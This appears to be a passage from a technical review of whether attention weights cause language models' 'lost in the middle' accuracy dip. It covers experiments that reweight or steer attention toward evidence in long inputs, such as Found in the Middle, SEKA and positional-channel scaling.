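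Each order changes both the documents' positions and the attention they receive, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The preprint also includes a proof that more attention on the correct document raises the probability of the right answer. The proof assumes that the documents' vectors don't overlap and that the correct document's value vector points exactly towards the answer, which almost guarantees the result. In real models, value vectors can be short or partly cancel one another, so more attention may not help.

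### Wrong answers with attention on the evidence

Models that process images provide the clearest counterexamples. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deeper layers gave much more attention to image regions that people had marked as evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for models that read text from images, which gave the evidence only slightly less attention when they answered incorrectly.

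In the visual puzzles of *Mind's Eye* (2026), attention to the correct option correlated with answering correctly at 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. Even in the quarter of cases with the most attention on the correct option, models got only 35.7% right, while people scored above 80%.

These results are compatible with an attention threshold like the one in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If a model already attends enough to the evidence, its remaining errors must have other causes, and attention won't predict them. The comparison with the rest of an image is also lenient, because evidence can receive more attention than its surroundings and still receive too little for a correct answer.

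### Attention and accuracy at each position

Few studies report both attention and accuracy for evidence at different positions. *AttentionRetriever* (2026), which uses attention weights to search long documents, found that attention located a hidden sentence at least as often in the middle as elsewhere. The paper concludes that the "lost in the middle" problem affects the attention layers less than it affects the models' answers.

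*LongCrafter* (2026), a paper on training data for long inputs, found closer agreement between attention and accuracy. It placed the evidence at five positions among 20 documents and measured both retrieval accuracy and the attention mass on the evidence. Models trained on its data had nearly perfect accuracy at all five positions and the highest attention mass. Models trained on other data did worse as the evidence moved later, so they were weakest at the end of the list rather than the middle. Accuracy fell as low as 40% for one version of Qwen2.5-7B.

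This agreement may arise partly because the answer a model gives affects where it attends. *LongCrafter* measured attention while the models were writing their responses. A model has to attend to the evidence to copy the right answer from it, but has less need to once it has started on a wrong answer. Low attention could then be a result of the error instead of its cause. Measuring attention before the first word of the answer, as Yinuo Liu did, avoids this problem, but that study doesn't show how attention and accuracy vary together from one position to the next.

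## Changing the attention weights and watching the curve

To test whether attention affects accuracy, researchers have changed the attention weights inside models and recorded what happens to the position curve. In several models, moving more weight to evidence in the middle of the input made answers more accurate. This shows that attention can affect the curve, but not that low attention caused the dip, because extra attention could compensate for a dip with another cause.

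### What a successful repair proves

Suppose a model answers correctly whenever the evidence contributes at least 2 units towards the right answer. The contribution is the evidence's attention weight times the strength of its value vector in that direction. In both invented models below, evidence at the start has a weight of 0.30 and a strength of 10, so it contributes 3 units. Both models give the wrong answer when the evidence is in the middle.

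| | Weight in the middle | Strength in the middle | Contribution | Contribution with doubled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Doubling the attention weight fixes the position curve in both models, although Model B never gave the middle less attention. Its early layers encoded the evidence poorly, and the extra weight compensated for that.

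A stricter test would give evidence in the middle the same attention weight it gets at the start. This would repair Model A and leave Model B unchanged. The reverse test would lower the weight at the start to its value in the middle, which would make Model A, but not Model B, fail at the start. In a real network, experimenters would have to match the weights in many heads and layers at once. They would also have to take the extra weight from other tokens, because each head's weights add up to 1.

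Measuring accuracy at the two ends of the input helps show whether an intervention specifically corrects a lack of attention to the middle. If accuracy rises as much at the ends as in the middle, the intervention probably has a more general effect.

Removing attention to part of the input tests whether the model's behavior depends on it. When Salvatore, Wang and Zhang disrupted attention to the first token, two small models lost their U-shaped curve. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) blocked attention from the last input token to both the evidence and the model's earlier answer. Across nine models, average accuracy fell by 37 to 39 points on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, but changed little on FOLIO, a set of logic problems. Individual models changed more on FOLIO, but some improved and others got worse. The blocked and unblocked runs used different software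 and separately generated conversations, so the paper treats the comparison as descriptive.

An intervention can fail because it never changed the attention weights. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) added a bias, taken from a graph of related concepts, to a model's attention scores. Switching the bias off left the ratio of attention on the evidence to attention on distractors unchanged, although that ratio had seemed to show that the bias worked. The average bias was 0.002, which multiplies a token's exponentiated score by only 1.002, while the scores had a standard deviation of 4.30. Making the bias 10,000 times larger changed 136 answers and made them significantly worse overall, but the ratio still did not rise.

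### Subtracting the position bias

*Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to flatten the curve. It tested two models from 2023, Vicuna-7B v1.5 and Tulu 2 7B, on the 20-document task from the original "lost in the middle" experiments.

The researchers first looked at questions that Vicuna got wrong with the evidence in tenth place. For each document, they averaged the attention weights from the last token of the prompt over the document's tokens, all heads and all 32 layers. The averages formed a U-shaped curve. The inputs listed the distractors from most to least relevant, which could have explained the high values near the start, but the U-shape persisted when the researchers shuffled the documents. Attention to the first token of the input can't directly explain the peak at the start either, because the question came before the first document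 as well as after the last one. Idle heads that attend to punctuation or other early tokens could still have contributed to the peak.

The weights also depended on content. The tenth position received clearly more attention when it held the evidence than when shuffling had put another document there.

To see whether attention correlated with use, Hsieh and colleagues found the document whose wording was most similar to each wrong answer, then divided the 20 documents into the ten with the most attention and the ten with the least. The most similar document was in the high-attention group for 526 questions (74%) and in the low-attention group for 186 (26%). Chance would give an even split. But Vicuna's answers resembled the first document especially often, and documents near the start also got more attention, so position could explain both. The researchers note that attention weights correlate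 with what a model writes but don't necessarily cause it.

They then proposed a simple model of the average attention a document receives:

Attn = rel + bias

Here rel depends on the document's relevance to the question, and bias depends only on its position. They tested the idea on 100 questions by changing the positions of documents. If one document gets more attention in third place than in tenth, other documents should too, and this held for 83% of comparisons. If one document gets more attention than another in the same place, it should also get more in other places, which held for 72%. The difference in attention between two documents should also stay the same when both are measured at a new position. The rank correlation between the differences at two positions was 0.76.

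These results support separate effects of relevance and position, but they are weak evidence that the effects are additive. A version that multiplies relevance and position reached a rank correlation of 0.75. It also fits the softmax better, because adding to a token's score multiplies its exponential.

The researchers next estimated the bias with a dummy document. They put the same uninformative text in each position, recorded the attention it received, and subtracted this from the attention the real document received there. This removes the bias only if relevance adds a fixed amount of attention at every position. Suppose the dummy gets 0.3 at the start and 0.1 in the middle. If relevance adds 0.2, the evidence gets 0.5 and 0.3, and subtraction leaves 0.2 in both places. If relevance doubles the attention instead, the evidence gets 0.6 and 0.2, and subtraction leaves 0.3 and 0.1, so the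 bias remains. When Tang and colleagues tuned a similar correction for sorting documents, they subtracted the bias for one model and divided by it for the other.

Even so, subtraction was very useful for finding evidence in the middle. The table shows how often each method ranked the evidence among the top three documents (Recall@3). The figures for random ranking come from simple arithmetic.

| Ranking method | 10 documents | 20 documents |
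|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Raw attention | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Asking the model whether each document is relevant | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Attention minus the dummy's attention | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Raw attention was barely better than chance at finding the evidence, while corrected attention found it among 20 documents about two thirds of the time. Vicuna's attention therefore contained a good deal of information about relevance that the position bias had hidden. This result covers only document ranking, since the model had not yet answered any questions with changed weights.

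### Accuracy at the ends of the input

Hsieh and colleagues redistributed attention among the documents according to the corrected values, keeping the total attention on the documents unchanged. They did this in all the heads of the last 16 layers, because changing the early layers sometimes made the output unstable.

The paper reports gains of 6 to 15 percentage points when the evidence is in the middle, although the smallest gain in its results is 5.2. The next table shows accuracy with 20 documents, before and after the change. SynthWiki is the collection of invented biographies that Peysakhovich and Lerer used. The last column measures the strength of the dip as Veseli and colleagues do, by summing the drop from the start to the middle and the drop from the end to the middle.

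| Task and model | Evidence 1st | 10th | 20th | Strength of the dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Vicuna | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 | 27.9 → 0 |
| Natural Questions, Tulu | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 | 32.9 → 32.5 |
| SynthWiki, Vicuna | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 | 26.7 → 24.1 |
| SynthWiki, Tulu | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 | 55.6 → 28.1 |

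In two of the four rows, the whole curve rose and the dip stayed almost as deep as before. Tulu on Natural Questions gained 7.8 points in the middle and 14.9 at the end. Vicuna's score of 0 on Natural Questions means only that its accuracy now fell steadily from the first position to the last.

Counting the tests with ten documents, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases. It fell in the other two, both with Vicuna on Natural Questions when the evidence came first. On average, accuracy rose by 0.3 points when the evidence came first, 8.3 when it was in the middle and 6.2 when it came last. In four of the eight settings, accuracy rose more with the evidence last than with it in the middle.

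If the bias mainly favoured the start, removing it would improve accuracy for evidence at the end as well as in the middle. That may be what happened on Natural Questions with Tulu, which was originally most accurate with the evidence first. It's a poor explanation for the SynthWiki result with Vicuna, which was already most accurate with the evidence at the end and gained the most there.

Besides removing a bias, the method concentrates attention on the documents that look most relevant, which should help wherever the evidence is. It does this by passing the corrected values through a softmax with a temperature of 0.00005, which strongly exaggerates small differences. A difference of 0.0001 between two documents' corrected values is only about a third of the average attention weight in an input of this length, but by the usual softmax formula it gives the document with the higher value e²,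 or about 7.4, times the weight of the other.

Another test fits this reading. The researchers first reordered the 20 documents with a different method, which usually moved the relevant ones out of the middle. Applying their correction after that raised average accuracy by a further 0.3 to 4.5 points.

Moving documents can also work much better than changing their attention weights. On the 20 invented biographies, repeated attention sorting raised Tulu's accuracy in the middle to 93.5%, compared with 75.2% for the correction. This may be because the correction often picked the wrong document. But moving a document also changes how the early layers process it, which redistributing attention in the last 16 layers can't do.

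The experiment is good evidence that attention weights affect accuracy in these two models. It doesn't set the weight on evidence in the middle equal to the weight the same evidence gets elsewhere, so it doesn't distinguish Model A from Model B. Hsieh and colleagues say that the root cause of the attention bias remains unclear and could lie in the training data, the architecture or the way models learn. Later papers sometimes describe the finding less carefully. Chowdhury, for example, says that Hsieh and colleagues traced the drop in accuracy "directly to the attention matrices".

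### Steering attention to the middle

A more recent experiment turned the position curve upside down. In March 2026, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, presented SEKA, a method that makes a model attend more to passages the user has marked. It changes the keys of the marked tokens before the model computes its attention scores. In simplified form:

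k′ = k + gPk

P picks out the part of the key k that lies in certain directions, and g sets how much to strengthen it. To find these directions, the researchers gave a model the same sentence with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one, and compared the keys. They then changed the keys only in the heads where the choice of question made the most difference.

Suppose a key is (3, 1) and P keeps only its first number. With g = 0.2, the key becomes (3.6, 1). For a query of (2, 0), the score before division by √d rises from 6 to 7.2. For a query of (−2, 0), it falls from −6 to −7.2, so the same change can also lower a token's weight. SEKA changes the weight indirectly, by strengthening the match or mismatch between the key and the query.

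The researchers tested three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on questions with 30 passages, one of which contained the answer. They steered attention toward roughly the fifth through twenty-fifth passages. Accuracy rose substantially when the answer was in the middle, and the usual dip in the curve became a peak.

This clearly shows that SEKA can control the curve, but doing so required no knowledge of what had caused the dip. SEKA strengthened the evidence and about 20 distractors when the evidence was in the middle, but only distractors when it was at either end. That would probably produce a peak in the middle even in a model whose curve was flat to begin with.

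Steering all 30 passages made the dip slightly worse. The largest gains were usually at the start or end, and accuracy in the middle sometimes fell. The softmax may explain this. If steering multiplied every passage's exponentials by the same factor, the passages would take weight from the question and the first token, but their shares relative to one another wouldn't change, so the ends would keep any advantage they had over the middle.

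The number of heads steered also affected the result. Qwen3-8B has 288 sets of keys and values, each shared by several heads. Steering about 41 to 48 of these sets flattened the curve without much loss at the ends. The best number may differ between models. A user would also have to know that the model neglects the middle before deciding to steer attention there.

For comparison, Li, Niu and colleagues also tested PASTA, an older method that rescales the attention weights after the softmax. Accuracy was generally lower than without steering, whether they applied it to the middle or to all the passages. But in another test, where the prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorised, PASTA raised the share of prompts on which Qwen3-4B preferred the new fact from 45% to 97%.

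### More attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (July 2026) started from the idea that punctuation and function words, such as articles and prepositions, pass information along a sentence. If so, giving these tokens more attention should help a model use earlier text. They added a fixed bias of up to 2 to these tokens' attention scores in every head and layer.

A bias of 2 multiplies a token's exponential in the softmax by 7.4, but the average weight on these tokens rose by only 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. That is far less than one would expect if the tokens had started with little of the weight. Still, the weights changed, unlike in *Concept-Grounded Attention*.

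The change brought no significant benefit in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, and it seemed to harm Llama-3.2-3B. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at 40 to 90, so the net effect was about zero. The researchers conclude that function words matter for what their vectors contain, not for how much attention they receive. They cite another of their experiments, in which adding commas at clause boundaries helped some models. A new comma gives later tokens an additional vector to read from, whereas the bias only adds weight to existing vectors. However, the researchers put the control tokens in random places, so the benefit may have come partly from where the commas were.

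These results provide little information about evidence in the middle of a long input. Extra weight on "the" and "of" doesn't add weight to the passage with the answer, and may take weight away from it.

A second experiment tests the effect of position more directly. Each input contained four similar sentences about invented people, with filler between them, and the researchers checked whether the model ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. The table compares two models of similar size. The middle columns show how far average attention had fallen from its level five tokens back.

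| Distance | Fall in attention, Llama-3.2-1B | Fall in attention, OPT-1.3B | Right name first, Llama-3.2-1B | Right name first, OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 45% | 38% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| 50 tokens | 85% | 79% | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| 80 tokens | 90% | 82% | 58.5% | 84.0% |

In Dangal and Shakya's figures, attention fell more steeply with distance in Llama than in the other model, and Llama was also worse at retrieving distant names. This is what we would expect if the fall of attention predicted retrieval, but they describe the gap between the models as the opposite and conclude that it doesn't.

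The results within each model support their conclusion better, since both models retrieved names more accurately as the distance grew and attention fell. Even this is uncertain, because increasing the distance also spread the competing sentences further apart, which may have made them easier to distinguish. GPT-2 also provides some support, since at 80 tokens it gave more attention to distant tokens than Llama did but ranked the right name first only 10% of the time. However, GPT-2 performed below chance at every distance and may be too weak for the task.

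The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, and no text was longer than 512 tokens. The Llama results with added attention come from two random seeds, and the researchers confirmed the change in the weights only at a distance of five tokens. At longer distances, the bias may have had less effect on the weights than they intended.

### A cause in the early layers

Something must in turn cause the low attention weights in the middle. Yu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B gave a matching pair less attention when it was in the middle of a list, and in the same study they used several interventions to trace this back through the network.

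The simplest intervention doubled the attention weight on the matching pair when that pair was 25th of 50, and accuracy at that position rose. The researchers take this as confirmation that biased attention largely causes the position curve. As with Model B, improving accuracy by increasing attention isn't enough to establish that.

In their next experiment, they changed the causal mask in layers 2 to 8 so that the tokens of the matching pair could attend only to themselves and the first token of the input. They left the later layers alone and measured attention in layers 15 to 20. Both attention to the pair and accuracy rose, wherever the pair was in the input. When the pair was in the middle, attention to it rose almost to the level for a pair at the start.

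The later heads had the same parameters, mask and positional encoding as before. They gave the pair more weight because they received different vectors from the early layers. So the low weights in the middle resulted partly from earlier processing.

Changing the positional encoding had less effect. Giving the matching pair the last pair's position numbers raised attention to it somewhat, but accuracy rarely reached the level seen when the matching pair really was at the start or end. Giving it the first pair's numbers lowered both attention and accuracy if it was near the end.

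Each pair's tokens normally take in information from all the earlier pairs, but the changed mask blocks this. The matching pair may therefore have had cleaner vectors, which would attract more attention and also be easier to copy from. Researchers could separate the two effects by changing the mask in the early layers and holding the later attention weights at their original values. If accuracy still rose, the cleaner vectors would be helping in some way other than by attracting attention.

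Yu and colleagues then looked for the position information in the vectors. They averaged Mistral's vectors over 2,000 random texts and searched for single numbers, or channels, that rose or fell steadily from the start of the text to the end. One was channel 213. Changing the causal mask shifted it considerably, while changing the position numbers hardly affected it.

Subtracting 0.3 from this channel at the 26th pair raised attention to that pair above the level of the first pair. The same happened at the 36th pair, although that pair was the wrong one. The channel therefore affects how much attention a pair gets, whether or not the pair is relevant.

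To reduce the position bias, the researchers multiplied one such channel by a small or negative number in the middle layers. They used the altered vectors only to compute the last token's query and the keys it is compared with, and left the values unchanged. Any effect on the answer therefore had to come through the last token's attention weights. The table shows accuracy before and after this change for four of the eight models, with 20 documents.

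| Model | Evidence 1st | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.4 → 33.6 | 30.6 → 40.6 | 38.2 → 51.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 70.4 → 63.8 | 46.8 → 53.6 | 47.8 → 55.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 72.4 → 67.4 | 52.2 → 53.6 | 54.4 → 59.4 |
| MPT-30B | 75.6 → 75.0 | 39.0 → 41.6 | 39.6 → 44.0 |

In six of the eight models, accuracy rose more at the twentieth position than at the tenth. The change seems to help all later positions by reducing the advantage of the start, rather than correcting a specific neglect of the middle. Yu and colleagues also interpret the channel mainly as a source of bias towards the beginning.

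They also varied the strength of the change. In Vicuna-7B, multiplying the channel by more than 1 moved attention towards the start of the list, and a large enough negative factor moved it towards the end. Attention was most balanced, and average accuracy highest, with factors between 0.5 and −1. Since the factor could move attention in either direction, the effect is hard to explain as a side effect of disturbing the network.

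The method doesn't always help. With 140 pairs of identifiers, it raised MPT-30B's average accuracy from 50.7% to 65.9% but lowered Llama-2-13B's from 71.0% to 53.9%. On a broader set of long-text tasks, average scores changed little. The researchers also chose the channel and factor for each model based on results from 100 retrieval problems, so the experiments show that some channels can shift the curve but don't show whether a typical channel does.

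### Why the results differ

The experiments increased attention to different parts of the input. Extra weight mostly helped when it went to the passage with the answer, but not when it went to function words. Steering attention to a whole region helped if the evidence was inside it. Because these are different interventions, the failure with function words doesn't contradict the gains with evidence.

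The choice of heads also matters. If a few heads retrieve the evidence and others keep track of grammar or do nothing, changing all of them disrupts useful work for little gain. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) moved attention between the image, the user's text and the system's instructions in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Doing this in every head was mostly harmful, and moving more than 30% of the weight tended to make the model stop working.

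SEKA's control experiments support this. The researchers replaced its learned directions with random ones. On a task where the model must change "he" and "she" to "they", Qwen3-4B scored 90.5 without steering, 88.7 with random directions in the selected heads, and 37.0 with random directions in all the heads. In the test with contradicted facts, random directions in the selected heads scored 95%, compared with 99% for the learned ones. For that task, choosing suitable heads seems to matter more than finding the right direction.

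Finally, extra attention can help only if the evidence was getting too little. For example, above the threshold that Yinuo Liu found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, more attention would probably change few answers. Mistral-7B already averaged 94.2% on the 140 identifier pairs, and scaling its channel did not change that average. Yu and colleagues expect little improvement on such tests for newer models like Qwen2.5, which already retrieve almost perfectly.
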